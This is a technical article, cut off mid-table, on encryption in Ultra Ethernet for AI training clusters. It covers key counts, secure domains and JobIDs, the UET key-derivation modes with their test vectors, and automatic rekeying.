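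The protection is weak as well. The researchers had to use AES in its simplest mode, which turns identical blocks into identical encrypted blocks, so an eavesdropper could tell, for example, where a long run of zeros begins and ends. The packets carry no authentication tag, so the receiver can't detect changes. The receiving server also has to decrypt in software. The researchers assume an attacker who can listen between the servers and the switch, yet the sending server's packets travel to the switch unencrypted.

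Bångsbo and colleagues call the design viable for production use, but their measurements don't support that for a training cluster, where packets are far larger than 128 bytes and links are more than ten times as fast. The experiment is better evidence that encryption needs dedicated hardware. Intel has also been phasing out the Tofino since 2025.

### Counting keys for 10,000 endpoints

Speed is only part of the problem. Consider a job with 10,000 endpoints in which every endpoint sends data to every other, as in the exchange between experts in some models. Each endpoint has 9,999 peers, and the number of pairs is

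10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

With IPsec, each pair of adapters has to agree on keys, and each adapter stores state for 9,999 peers. Each direction needs its own entry, so there are 19,998 entries per adapter and nearly 200 million across the job. With PSP, the receiver doesn't need a table, but each endpoint still has to obtain and store a key for every peer it sends to. Ultra Ethernet uses one shared domain key, so an adapter needs only a single entry.

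| Scheme | For sending, per endpoint | For receiving, per endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 9,999 keys | 9,999 keys |
| PSP, one connection per peer | 9,999 keys | 1 device key |
| One shared domain key | 1 key | The same key |

Pairwise keys alone need a manageable amount of memory. At Google's figure of 256 bytes per entry, 19,998 entries take up about 5 megabytes, a thousandth of the amount that made IPsec impractical for Google. But the total is much larger if each connection has its own key. With eight processes per endpoint and a connection between every two processes on different endpoints, each adapter would have 639,936 connections and need about 330 megabytes. An adapter that serves several jobs needs enough memory for the keys of all of them.

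Agreeing on keys may be a greater burden than storing them. Two endpoints can't exchange encrypted data until they have finished their handshake. When a machine fails, its replacement has to complete 9,999 handshakes before it can communicate with all the other machines.

One argument for pairwise keys is that few jobs use every pair, so adapters could set up keys only when needed. In a ring allreduce, for example, an endpoint sends to one neighbour and receives from another, so it needs keys for only two peers. Setting up keys on demand works for a job with a fixed pattern of communication, but it helps less with a mixture-of-experts model, where the first exchange would trigger all the handshakes at once.

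A shared key has its own drawbacks. Extracting a domain key from one adapter exposes the traffic between all pairs in the job, whereas extracting all of that adapter's pairwise keys exposes only its own conversations, which are 0.02% of the pairs. A shared key also lets any member impersonate another unless something else prevents it. Removing an endpoint is harder because all the remaining members need a new key, while with pairwise keys its peers only delete their entries for it. Members must also avoid reusing each other's nonces, a constraint that pairwise keys don't impose.

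### Falcon, MetaRoCE and a successor to IPsec

Ultra Ethernet is not the only recent attempt to replace older RDMA transports, and its rivals treat encryption differently.

Falcon, a transport Google designed for storage, AI training and high-performance computing, has its own encryption. Google published it through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group that shares data center designs. *Introduction to Falcon Reliable Transport* (Li, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) says that Falcon authenticates and encrypts all the data it carries for protocols such as RDMA, using either PSP or IPsec's packet format. Falcon is available on Intel's E2000 series of adapters.

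Encryption is easier to fit into Falcon than into UET because Falcon is built around connections. The Open Compute Project's overview of the Falcon specification, *OCP-NET-Falcon* (2024), describes per-connection security for both ordered and unordered connections. A stolen connection key therefore does less damage than a stolen key shared across a domain, but a job in which all endpoints communicate needs a separate key for each connection.

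Meta released MetaRoCE through the same group in August 2026, with a specification, reference software and compliance tests. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring et al., 2026) describes a transport that resembles UET. Every packet carries its own destination in memory, and the adapter spreads packets over many paths and recovers from losses, so the switches don't have to prevent them.

None of these features hides data or proves who sent it. Operators should not assume that MetaRoCE encrypts anything unless the specification and their adapter's documentation both confirm it. MetaRoCE selects a path by changing the UDP source port. If operators add IPsec and it encrypts that port, the adapter has to put an equivalent value in an outer header so that switches can still spread the packets across paths.

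The IETF is working on Enhanced ESP (EESP), a successor to ESP, the packet format that IPsec uses for encryption. ESP has no version number in its header, so devices along the path can't recognise a revised format. EESP adds room for flow identifiers and can leave some inner headers readable, as PSP does.

In July 2026, Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, proposed a way to use the new format without a table of keys. The three work for Huawei and China Mobile, and they cite both PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security sublayer as models. All authorised endpoints receive the same root keys and compute a master secret from them. For each packet they then derive

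data key = KDF(master secret, profile label, context, output length)

The context must include an identifier for the group that shares the secret, an identifier for the device or connection, an epoch number and, where necessary, the direction of the traffic. The receiver takes these values from the packet or its own configuration and computes the same key. If it can't reconstruct the context exactly, it must reject the packet rather than try other values.

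This proposal specifies only encryption and leaves the transport to other protocols. That would be its main advantage over UET's security sublayer, since one scheme could cover RoCE, storage traffic and anything else that runs over IP. The proposal is also meant to let several adapters share root keys, so that one can take over from another without copying a table of keys.

Nobody can deploy the scheme yet because the draft doesn't specify the key derivation function or the exact packet layout. It also leaves open how a receiver that keeps no state for each sender can recognise replayed packets. The draft expires in January 2027 unless renewed. Xia and colleagues warn operators to consider how much a stolen root key would expose when many machines share it. The same concern applies to any scheme that replaces pairwise keys with a common secret, including Ultra Ethernet's.

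### Reasons to keep IPsec or MACsec

UET's encryption protects only UET packets, but a cluster also carries other traffic. Administrators log in over TCP, and many storage systems use RoCE. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* expects RoCE and UET to coexist for some time. An operator who encrypts the training traffic but not the storage traffic may still expose the model, because the job regularly saves its weights over the storage network.

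Some traffic between accelerators doesn't use IP. Version 1.0 of ESUN, an OCP specification for the short-range Ethernet links that join accelerators into a larger unit, removes the IP header to save space. IPsec therefore can't protect this traffic, as Converge Digest reports, but MACsec can. ESUN networks can have several layers of switches, and MACsec would still leave the data readable in each switch.

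IPsec remains useful between sites. Google uses PSP within and between its own data centers, but still uses IPsec for links between sites that have to work with other companies' equipment. An operator that trains one model across two rented buildings is in a similar position.

MACsec can also hide the IP addresses of UET-encrypted traffic on the cable. UET leaves them in clear because switches need to read them, so someone tapping a cable could see which machines work together, how much they exchange and when. *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends using all three protocols together for reasons like this. The article promotes Rambus, which sells designs for all three, and it doesn't say how much power or latency the extra layers add. The operator of a cluster in a single locked hall may reasonably decide that hiding addresses doesn't justify an encryption engine on every switch port.

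Small jobs may not need a shared key. With 16 endpoints there are 120 pairs, and each adapter has 15 peers, which existing IPsec hardware can handle. If the adapters already support IPsec at link speed, the operator gets separate keys for each pair of machines without replacing any equipment.

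## Deciding which jobs share a secure domain

An operator who chooses shared keys has to decide which adapters get the same key. A protected packet carries its job number and secure domain number in separate fields, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) does not fix how the two relate. An operator can give each job its own domain, put several jobs in one domain, or let one job use several domains.

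### The JobID and the secure domain identifier

The JobID indicates which job a packet claims to come from. The secure domain identifier (SDI) indicates which secret protects the packet.

| | JobID | SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the packet | 24 bits | 24 bits |
| Assigned by | The job launcher or other provisioning software | The domain manager, which creates domains and distributes their keys |
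| Unique among | Jobs running at the same time on the reachable network | Domains on the reachable network |
| On the wire | Normally encrypted | Always readable |
| Use at the receiver | Finds the process and authorizes access to memory | Finds the key |

The SDI has to stay unencrypted because the receiver needs it to find the key. According to Hoefler and colleagues, the security sublayer encrypts the semantic header, which contains the JobID. Someone tapping a cable can therefore see which domain a packet belongs to, but not which of the domain's jobs sent it.

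Neither number is a secret. The consortium compares assigning JobIDs to assigning VXLAN network numbers, and an operator may use the same number for the job, the domain and the virtual network. Matching numbers make logs easier to read, but the adapters don't depend on the match.

If a packet passes the receiver's tag check, a member of the domain sent it and nobody changed the JobID on the way. The check doesn't show whether the sender was entitled to that JobID, which depends on the sending machine.

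### How a process gets its JobID and domain

A program that uses libfabric opens a separate communication point for each service, such as a library for collective operations or a storage client. Libfabric calls this an endpoint too, but unlike a fabric endpoint, it belongs to a single process. The process gets its JobID and domain when it opens the service:

1. The program asks libfabric to open the service.
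2. The adapter vendor's libfabric plug-in sends the kernel driver a request with the process ID, the name of the service and the IP address of the fabric endpoint.
3. The driver passes the request to a privileged process on the same machine. On Linux, this process has to run as root.
4. The privileged process consults the cluster's provisioning system. It returns the JobID, the rest of the address and, for a protected service, the security bindings. These include the SDI, the sender's number within the domain and the cipher settings.
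5. The driver programs the adapter with the security bindings and the information it needs to validate the JobID.
6. The driver returns the address to the program without the security bindings.

A job launcher can also do most of this in advance by registering a JobID, with the security bindings, for a given process and service. The driver keeps the entry until the program opens the service. In both cases the driver installs the keys separately, and the program never handles them.

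A program may know its JobID and can supply it in a libfabric call. In that case, the consortium requires the hardware to validate the JobID so that the program can't use another job's. More generally, a trusted layer on the sending machine must assign or validate every JobID. The operating system can be that layer only if the operator trusts it. A customer who rents a whole server controls its operating system and driver, so the operator of such a service needs adapters that enforce the JobID independently of both.

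If an administrator enables fallback JobIDs, any service for which the provisioning system supplies no JobID gets the JobID 16,777,215. On a shared cluster, all such services then appear to belong to the same job, even if they have different owners.

Services in the same process can have different bindings. For example, a training program can use one domain for gradients and another for storage. An adapter must also support protected and unprotected services at the same time.

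### What the receiving adapter checks

The receiving adapter looks up the SDI in its key database and discards the packet if the database has no entry for that domain. Otherwise, it checks the tag and decrypts the packet. It can then read the address and find the service the packet is meant for. Before going further, it must check that this service accepts packets from this domain, a step the consortium calls binding verification.

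The tag can't replace this check, because one adapter may belong to several domains. Suppose a machine uses one domain for its training job and another for monitoring, and the whole cluster shares the monitoring key. A process from another job sends a packet under the monitoring domain but addresses it to the training service. The adapter has the monitoring key, so it verifies the tag and decrypts the packet. Only the binding check shows that the packet should not reach the training service.

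An endpoint can also host several jobs in different domains. The consortium explicitly allows several jobs per endpoint, although SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* describes each fabric endpoint as assigned to one job. That description fits the simplest adapters, which may support only one JobID at a time.

If the binding check fails, the adapter drops the packet and reports the failure locally. It must not send an error or a negative acknowledgement, so an attacker learns little. This also makes configuration mistakes harder to diagnose, because the sender retransmits, gets no usable answer and eventually gives up, as if the network had failed. An engineer can find the cause in the receiving adapter's reports.

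The adapter doesn't check whether the JobID belongs to the SDI. The consortium left this check out because it would require a server to store a list of every client job allowed in a domain, and the list would grow with the number of clients. As a result, encryption can't distinguish between two jobs that share a domain, and the receiver relies on the sending machine to supply the right JobID.

### Which jobs may use a buffer

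A packet that reaches the right service still needs permission to use a particular piece of memory. Relative addresses include the JobID, so a packet with a different JobID reaches different buffers or none, and no separate check is necessary.

An absolute address leads to the server's process regardless of the client's job, so the adapter must compare the JobID with each buffer's permissions. If it only checked that the endpoint supports the JobID, every client of a storage server could use every other client's buffers.

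A server can open a buffer to one job or to any job. The result depends on the libfabric call, and some of the defaults are permissive:

| What the server's program does | Who may use the memory |
|---|---|
| Posts a receive buffer on a service with a single JobID, using the basic methods | Only that job |
| Posts a receive buffer on a service set up for several JobIDs and names one | Only that job |
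| Does the same without naming a JobID | Any job |
| Registers memory for remote access with the extended call (`fi_mr_regattr`) and supplies a JobID | Only that job |
| Registers memory in any other way | Any job |

The last row matters most for storage. A programmer who uses the ordinary registration call, `fi_mr_reg`, opens the memory to every job that can reach the service. A client still has to provide a valid memory key, but the consortium lets applications choose these keys, partly so that they can use well-known values and avoid exchanging keys. A well-known key does not keep other clients out.

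Servers can reduce the risk by opening a memory buffer for a single operation, after which no other message can use it. The consortium recommends single-use buffers as a building block for secure client-server protocols, although libfabric needs extensions to support them for remote reads and writes.

The rules have been stable so far. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) list no changes to them, and its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only an editorial clarification about the scope of memory keys.

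### Four ways to group jobs

The consortium considered four use cases when it designed the security sublayer. They differ in which adapters can decrypt which traffic:

| Use case | Adapters that can decrypt a packet |
|---|---|
| One job in a domain | All adapters in that job |
| Several jobs in a domain | All adapters in all of those jobs |
| Clients and a server | The client's adapter and the server's |
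| Inference for several tenants, set up as clients and a server | The tenant's adapter and those of the inference service |

In the first two cases, encryption does not isolate processes in the same domain from each other. They still can't normally read each other's messages, because the keys stay in a trusted part of the adapter, which delivers data only to the intended process. JobIDs, memory keys and the operating system also keep processes apart. But if one of these fails, or someone extracts the key from an adapter, encryption won't protect a process from other members of the domain.

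Giving each job its own domain is the obvious choice when jobs belong to different customers. A stolen key then exposes only one job, and the operator can delete the domain when the job ends. The drawback is that, for each job, the domain manager has to create a domain and supply every adapter with keys before the processes can communicate.

An administrator can keep a domain's state between runs to save time. If the key also stays the same, an adapter that takes part only in the second run could decrypt recorded packets from the first. Reusing the key is reasonable for repeated runs by the same team, but not for machines that pass from one customer to another.

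Several jobs can share a domain when they don't need isolation from each other. A research team that launches hundreds of short experiments may prefer to set up one domain and run them all in it. The jobs keep separate JobIDs, so their messages don't end up in each other's buffers. However, a key stolen from any of the machines exposes every experiment, and a key change affects them all.

Hardware limits can also force jobs to share a domain. In principle, a 24-bit SDI allows nearly 16.8 million domains, but each adapter supports only a certain number. The domain manager collects these limits from all endpoints and chooses a compatible, continuous range of SDIs, so the adapter with the smallest limit may determine how many domains the cluster can have. If that limit were 64, an operator running 200 jobs at once could not give each its own domain. Buyers should ask vendors how many domains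 an adapter supports, since the consortium's description of the range sets no minimum.

A storage service needs a different arrangement because it communicates with customers who must not read each other's data. In the client-server case, the server and its clients belong to one domain, but each client has its own key. The server can compute any client's key from its own secret, as the next section explains, so it can decrypt everything it receives. A client can decrypt only what the server sends to it. The service needs only one SDI, and its adapter doesn't have to store a key for each client.

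The alternative is a separate domain for each customer, with the storage server as a member of all of them. This limits the damage if someone steals the server's secret for one domain, but it uses an SDI and a database entry on the server for every customer, which becomes impractical for a service with thousands of them.

The fourth case is an inference service whose accelerators run different models for different tenants. The consortium suggests that operators use client-server keys here too. These keys protect a tenant's requests and answers against other tenants, but not against the service itself.

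The operator also makes some of the design decisions. If several accelerators share one model, they need a domain with a shared key, because clients with different keys can't decrypt each other's packets. When tenants supply their own confidential models, giving each tenant's group of accelerators a separate domain keeps a stolen key from exposing the other tenants' traffic. If two models run on the same accelerator, separate domains don't isolate them inside its memory.

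### A cluster with two tenants

An example cluster has 820 fabric endpoints, one per machine. Tenant A trains a model in job A1 and fine-tunes each new version in job A2. Tenant B trains its own model in job B1. All three jobs save their results to the same storage service.

| Group | Endpoints | JobID |
|---|---|---|
| A1, training | 400 | 101 |
| A2, fine-tuning | 100 | 102 |
| B1, training | 300 | 201 |
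| Storage service | 20 | 900 |

The same team at tenant A runs both jobs, and A2 fetches weights directly from A1's machines. These two jobs can share a domain. Tenant B needs its own, and the storage service needs a third:

| SDI | Members | Endpoints | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A1 and A2 | 500 | One shared key |
| 21 | B1 | 300 | One shared key |
| 30 | The storage servers, with A1, A2 and B1 as clients | 820 | A separate key for each client |

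Each training machine belongs to two domains and each storage server to one. A process in A1 opens two services. The driver binds the gradient service to domain 11 and the storage service to domain 30.

When A1 saves its weights, the process sends them under SDI 30 with JobID 101 and an absolute address. The storage server's adapter computes the key for that client, checks the tag and decrypts the packet. It finds the storage service, confirms that the service accepts domain 30, checks that job 101 may use the buffer, and writes the data. Tenant B's adapters can't decrypt this traffic, though they belong to the same domain.

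Separately launched jobs have different JobIDs, so A1 can't directly use relative addressing to transfer data to A2. The operator can create another JobID, say 103, that spans both jobs. Each process then has one set of buffers for its own job and another for the exchange. Alternatively, the transfer can use absolute addressing, as with the storage service.

### What a wrong grouping exposes

Suppose the operator puts all 820 endpoints into one domain with one shared key. Every job runs as before, and no adapter reports an error. Tenant B's programs still can't normally read tenant A's gradients, because those packets go to other machines and carry other JobIDs.

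But tenant B's 300 adapters now hold the key to tenant A's traffic. Anyone who extracts the key from one adapter and can record network packets can read tenant A's weights and gradients. With the original grouping, the same theft would expose B1's own training traffic, plus the storage traffic of the machine with that adapter.

Forged writes also become easier. If tenant B controls its servers' operating systems and the adapters don't enforce JobIDs independently, tenant B can send packets with JobID 101. These packets would have a valid tag, an accepted domain and the right JobID, so an adapter in A1 would write their data into A1's memory if they also included a valid memory key and offset. With the original grouping, the attempt fails whatever the JobID, because tenant B has no key for domain 11.

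A less obvious mistake is to keep domains 11 and 21 but give all 820 adapters in domain 30 the same key. The gradients are still safe from the other tenant, but each checkpoint contains the complete weights and crosses the network under that shared key. Tenant B could therefore get the weights from a checkpoint without having to reconstruct them from individual exchanges between accelerators.

Even with a correct grouping, data in the storage server's memory can be exposed if the server registers that memory with the ordinary call, which lets any job use it. B1 is a legitimate client in domain 30, so its packets pass the tag check and the binding check. With a valid memory key, B1 could read tenant A's data while that data is in the server's memory. To prevent this, the storage software has to name the permitted job when it registers each region.

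The operator can also draw the domains too narrowly. If A1 and A2 have separate domains, A2's requests for weights fail, and its machines receive no error explaining why. No data leaks, but an engineer in a hurry may fix the problem by merging more domains than necessary. It is safer to add a domain for the exchange alone and bind only the services with JobID 103 to it. This requires one more SDI, but each job still has its own key for its gradients.

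## Choosing how each adapter gets its key

Once the operator has decided which adapters belong to a domain, each of them needs a key. An adapter can encrypt packets with the 256-bit domain key itself, or with a packet key computed from it. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium defines three modes:

| Mode | What each adapter stores | What encrypts a packet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The domain key | The domain key |
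| Cluster | The domain key | A key computed from the domain key and the sender's identifier |
| Client-server | Servers store the domain key, clients only keys of their own | A key specific to the client, whichever side is sending |

An adapter that offers encryption must support direct mode. The consortium recommends the other two modes but doesn't require them, so a buyer can't assume that an adapter with UET encryption can derive keys. Each adapter reports its modes as a three-bit value, where 001 means direct mode only and 111 means all three. Adapter makers don't have to design key derivation themselves. Rambus advertises a hardware design that includes it, the *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)*, which runs at up to 1.6 terabits per second.

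### Direct mode: one key for everyone

In direct mode, the sender and the receiver each look up the domain in their key database and use the key stored there. Each database entry can hold two domain keys so that members can move from an old key to a new one, and one bit in the packet indicates which key applies. Neither side has to compute a key, which keeps the hardware simple.

The difficulty is that all members share one supply of nonces. The sender's packet count and a related number, the epoch, take up 64 of a nonce's 96 bits, which leaves 32 to identify the sender. That is enough for an IPv4 address or a 32-bit secure source identifier (SSI). The domain manager assigns each member an SSI, which the member writes into every packet it sends.

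An IPv6 address has 128 bits, too many to fit in the nonce, so direct mode over IPv6 requires SSIs, which add four bytes to each packet. Without an SSI, an IPv6 packet's nonce contains the domain number, which is the same for all senders. Two adapters sending their thousandth packets in the same epoch would then use the same nonce with the same key.

Before encrypting, the adapter XORs the nonce with a 96-bit mask. Everything else in the nonce is readable in the packet, so without the mask an eavesdropper would know the exact value that goes into the cipher. Hoefler and colleagues explain that the mask counters fixed-nonce attacks. In such an attack, someone compares packets encrypted with the same nonce under many different keys, hoping to recover any one of the keys.

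The receiver has to apply the same mask to decrypt the packet, so in direct mode every member's database must hold the mask along with the key. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026) list a clarification of how to create the mask, so direct-mode implementers should work from version 1.0.3 or later.

### Cluster mode: one key for each sender

In cluster mode, every member stores the same domain key but encrypts with a packet key of its own:

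packet key = KDF(domain key, "U1", epoch ‖ rekey field ‖ source)

The symbol ‖ means joining values end to end, and "U1" is the label for this use of the function. The epoch is a 16-bit number that the domain manager advances, for example when an adapter has restarted and lost its packet count. The rekey field comes from the packet counter and lets the key change automatically. The source is the sender's SSI or IP address.

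A receiver finds all these values in the packet, so it can compute the right key without a handshake, even for a sender it has never received packets from before.

Separate packet keys have several advantages over direct mode. Two senders can safely use the same nonce because their keys differ, so IPv6 works without SSIs. AES-GCM can safely encrypt only a limited number of packets under one key, and in cluster mode that limit applies to each sender separately. If a packet key leaks but the domain key does not, the leak exposes only one sender's traffic from the period when that key is in use.

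Cluster mode does not isolate members from each other. Each member has the domain key, so it can compute every other member's packet key and use it to read or forge packets. Duplicate identifiers are as dangerous as in direct mode, because two adapters with the same SSI would derive the same packet key, count their packets from zero and produce the same nonces. An operator who uses IP addresses as identifiers has to make sure that no two members have the same address. Duplicates can occur when two sites with the same private address range are joined.

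This approach requires extra computation, mostly at the receiver. A sender can keep its packet key until one of the inputs changes, but a receiver handles packets from many senders and needs the right key to decrypt each packet. It could derive the key every time or cache recently used keys. Xia and colleagues expressly permit such a cache in their similar proposal for IPsec, as long as it doesn't change the result.

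Deriving the key for every packet adds little work when the packets are large. With an IPv4 address or an SSI, the derivation takes three AES operations, whereas decrypting 4,096 bytes of data takes 256, so the derivation adds about 1%. Decrypting 64 bytes takes only four operations, so the derivation adds 75%. An operator whose jobs send many small messages should measure the message rate in both modes.

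### How the function computes a key

The derivation follows SP 800-108, a standard from the US standards agency NIST, and uses AES-CMAC-256. This function takes a 256-bit key and a message and returns 128 bits that look random. One call returns too few bits, so the adapter makes three calls, putting 1, 2 or 3 in front of an otherwise identical message. NIST calls this counter mode, where the counter is the number of the call, not the packet counter.

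With an IPv4 address or an SSI, the message consists of these parts:

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 8 bits | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Label | 16 bits | "U1", or "U2" for packets from a server to its clients |
| Delimiter | 8 bits | Zero |
| Epoch | 16 bits | The current epoch |
| Rekey field | 32 bits | Selected bits of the packet counter, or zero |
| Endpoint | 32 bits | The sender's SSI or IPv4 address; with "U2", the recipient's |
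| Output length | 16 bits | 352 |

The epoch, rekey field and endpoint together form the 80-bit context. The whole message is 128 bits, exactly one AES block. A full IPv6 address makes the context longer, and 32 zero bits of padding bring the message to two blocks. The derivation then takes six AES operations instead of three.

The three calls return 384 bits in total. The first two results form the 256-bit packet key. The adapter uses 96 bits of the third result as the mask for the nonce and discards the other 32. In cluster mode, each sender therefore has its own key and mask, and nobody has to distribute either.

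The formula in version 1.0 of the specification puts the result of the second call before that of the first, and it doesn't specify which 96 bits of the third result to use. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.2 Release Notes* (2026) list a correction that makes the formula match the consortium's reference software, and a clarification about the mask. If two adapters joined the halves of the key in different orders, every packet between them would fail its tag check. An operator who combines adapters from different vendors should ask whether each vendor has adopted the correction.

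The derivation can't make up for a weak domain key. The consortium assumes that the domain key is secret, random and evenly distributed over all possible values, which rules out a key based on a password. It also encourages vendors to protect the derivation hardware against attackers who infer a key from a chip's power consumption. This protection matters most for an adapter that derives a key for every arriving packet, because it uses the domain key millions of times per second.

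### The IPv4 test vector

The consortium publishes examples with which engineers can test an implementation, along with the source code that generates them. The cluster-mode example for IPv4 starts from this domain key:

`0x34448a064292601b11a0978f56a2d34cf3fc35ede1a6bc04f8db3e5243a2b0ca`

The sender's address is 192.168.42.1. The packet contains the 64-bit value `0x1DC074E500000023`, which the consortium calls the time-stamp counter, although it doesn't record the time. The adapter derives the key as follows:

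1. It splits the 64-bit value. The first 16 bits, `1DC0`, are the epoch. The other 48 bits, `74E500000023`, are the packet counter.
2. It takes the upper 16 bits of the packet counter, `74E5`, and pads them with zeros to get the 32-bit rekey field, `000074E5`.
3. It writes the sender's address in hexadecimal, as `C0A82A01`.
4. It joins the epoch, the rekey field and the address into the context, `0x1dc0000074e5c0a82a01`.
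5. It puts the label and the delimiter in front of the context and the output length after it. "U1" is `5531` in ASCII and 352 is `0160` in hexadecimal, so the result is `0x5531001dc0000074e5c0a82a010160`.
6. It calls AES-CMAC-256 three times with the domain key, placing `01`, `02` and `03` in front of this value.

The packet key is

`0x151b4ddb30112971ddeff3213000ee74d8f18aac2135601f1e5215e505fed449`

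and the mask is

`0xa7c6992c26b0bd5dd5c20e0c`

An engineer can also use the example to determine the order of the two halves by comparing the first 16 bytes of the packet key with the output of each call.

The context does not include the lower 32 bits of the packet counter, `00000023`. The sender's next packet has a counter ending in `24` and uses the same packet key with a different nonce.

A second example, for a packet from a server to a client, uses the same domain key, epoch and address but changes the label to "U2" and the rekey field to zero. The resulting packet key begins with `245e67ab` and has no recognisable similarity to the key in the first example.

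### Changing the packet key automatically

The rekey field lets a sender switch to a new packet key without telling anyone. The adapter computes it from the packet counter with two settings, a mask and a shift:

rekey field = (packet counter AND rekey mask) >> rekey shift

This mask is separate from the one that hides the nonce. It can select up to 32 bits of the packet counter, and it sets the rest to zero. The shift then moves the selected bits to the right-hand end. The packet key changes whenever the selected bits change.

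In the test vector, the rekey mask is `0xFFFF00000000` and the shift is 32, which selects the upper 16 of the counter's 48 bits. These bits change once every 2³² (about 4.3 billion) packets. At the GPT-3 example's rate of 40 gigabytes per second, an adapter sending 4,096 bytes of data per packet would get a new key about every seven minutes. The 16 bits allow 65,536 keys, enough for eleven months at that rate.

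An operator can select lower bits to change keys more often. With a mask of `0xFFFFFF000000` and a shift of 24, the same adapter would change its key every 16.8 million packets, or every 1.7 seconds. A mask of zero turns automatic rekeying off.

The method suits a transport that delivers packets out of order. Around a key change, packets using the old and new keys may arrive in any order. Each packet contains its own counter, so the receiver can tell which key to use. All members of the domain must have the same mask and shift, or they will derive different keys.

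Automatic rekeying limits how much data each packet key encrypts. It gives no protection if someone steals the domain key, because the thief can compute every past and future packet key derived from it. It also doesn't stop an attacker from resending old packets. The domain manager still has to replace the domain key from time to time.

Version 1.0 of the specification lists the permitted values for the shift as 0 to 31, but its explanation of rekeying and its test vectors all use 32. The release notes for versions 1.0.2 and 1.0.3 list no change to this setting.

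The contradiction could cause a fault that is hard to find. A hardware designer who follows the list might store the shift in five bits, which can hold values up to 31. If an operator then enters 32, the adapter may drop the highest bit and store 0. The selected bits would no longer fit in the 32-bit rekey field, which would always be zero. The correct value is also zero for a sender's first 4.3 billion packets, so communication would work normally for several minutes. At the next packet, a correctly built adapter would change its key and the faulty one would not, and communication between them would fail.

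Operators can avoid the problem by choosing a shift of 31 or less. A mask of `0xFFFF80000000` with a shift of 31 changes the key every 2.1 billion packets and is valid under either reading. With a shift of 32, a short functional test won't reveal the fault unless the tester can start the packet counter just below 2³².

### Client-server mode: keys for clients A and B

In client-server mode, which suits storage and inference services, only the server S holds the domain key. Clients A and B each receive keys already derived for them by the server, or by the domain manager if it knows which members are clients. The idea comes from PSP, but UET has one secret for each domain instead of one for the whole adapter.

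A client uses direct mode and simply encrypts with the key it was given. The server derives the matching key for each packet:

| Packet | What the client does | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| A to S | Encrypts with its stored key | Computes KDF(domain key, "U1", epoch ‖ 0 ‖ A) |
| B to S | Encrypts with its stored key | Computes KDF(domain key, "U1", epoch ‖ 0 ‖ B) |
| S to A | Decrypts with its stored key | Computes KDF(domain key, "U2", epoch ‖ 0 ‖ A) |
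| S to B | Decrypts with its stored key | Computes KDF(domain key, "U2", epoch ‖ 0 ‖ B) |

For an incoming packet, the server uses the sender's identifier, as in cluster mode. For an outgoing packet, it uses the recipient's identifier, although the packet header still contains the server's own.

A can't decrypt B's traffic because it has neither B's key nor the domain key. A can't pose as B either. If A writes B's identifier into a packet, the server derives B's key, and the tag check fails because A encrypted the packet with a different key.

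The two labels give each direction its own key. Without them, the server would compute the same key for packets to A and packets from A, since all the other inputs are identical. An attacker could then record one of A's packets and send it back to A, where it might pass the tag check as a message from the server. Xia and colleagues also require a direction indicator wherever both directions use the same root keys.

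The consortium's example doesn't quite fit this scheme. It uses the name SDKa for both the key for packets from A and the key for packets to A, and A looks up both in the same database entry. Under the consortium's formulas, these are two different keys, each with its own nonce mask. A client in direct mode has no obvious place to store the second key, because the other slot in the entry is for key changes. The release notes for 1.0.2 and 1.0.3 don't mention the discrepancy. Vendors may have resolved it in different ways, so an operator should test traffic in both directions with the exact adapters involved. If the client and server handle the keys differently, the server may accept a request while the client discards the reply.

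### What clients cannot do with a finished key

Automatic rekeying isn't available in client-server mode. When client A's packet counter reached the next threshold, the server would derive a new key for A, but A couldn't do the same because it has only the finished key, not the domain key. The rekey field therefore has to stay zero. The server processes incoming packets as it does in cluster mode, so the operator should check that the domain's rekey mask is zero. Otherwise, clients would lose their connection once they had sent enough packets.

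The same applies to the epoch, which is also an input to the derivation. In direct mode, a new epoch changes only the nonces, and in cluster mode, each adapter computes its own new key. In client-server mode, clients need new keys from outside. Advancing the epoch for thousands of clients at once requires thousands of key deliveries, and a client that misses its delivery can't communicate with the server until it gets the new keys.

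Clients need SSIs over IPv6, and direct mode always needs them. The consortium has published a test vector for server mode over IPv6 without SSIs, but a client that follows the rules for direct mode couldn't use that configuration.

Clients can't communicate with each other through the domain because they have different keys. Servers can't either, because although they all have the domain key, the sending server would use the label "U2" and the receiving server would expect "U1". Storage servers that copy data among themselves therefore need another domain, in direct or cluster mode.

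### Choosing a mode for each domain

For a domain that holds one job or several jobs that trust each other, the consortium permits any mode. In practice, the choice is between direct and cluster.

Cluster mode is the better choice for long training runs with heavy traffic, because each key encrypts less data and changes automatically. It also saves four bytes per packet on IPv6 networks. In the example cluster, tenant A's domain 11 has 500 endpoints, and all of them have to support cluster mode. If one adapter doesn't, the operator has to replace it, leave it out or run the whole domain in direct mode.

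Direct mode makes sense for short jobs and for clusters with adapters from several vendors. It needs less configuration, and two adapters can't order the key's halves differently or use different rekey shifts, though they still need the same mask for the nonce. Choosing direct mode over cluster mode gives up little protection against a compromised member, because any member of a cluster-mode domain can compute all the packet keys.

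Domain 30, which connects the storage service to both tenants, needs client-server mode, but only the 20 storage servers have to derive keys. If the vendors have solved the second-key problem, the 800 training machines, which are the clients, can use direct mode, which every adapter with UET encryption supports. An operator with older adapters could then introduce client-server keys by upgrading only the storage servers.

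If the storage servers' adapters can't derive keys, the operator can instead give each tenant a separate storage domain in direct mode. With two tenants, each storage server then needs two database entries rather than one, and any adapter should be able to hold that many.

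## Encrypting and checking each packet

Once an adapter has its key, it puts a short security header in front of each packet's transport headers. The receiving adapter uses this header to find the key and rebuild the nonce, then checks the tag. A valid tag doesn't show that a packet is new, so the delivery sublayer has to catch packets that an attacker recorded and resent.

### The security header and its cost

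The Ultra Ethernet Consortium defines these fields for the security header:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 5 bits | Marks the packet as protected |
| SSI flag | 1 bit | Whether the header includes an SSI |
| Reserved | 1 bit | Unused |
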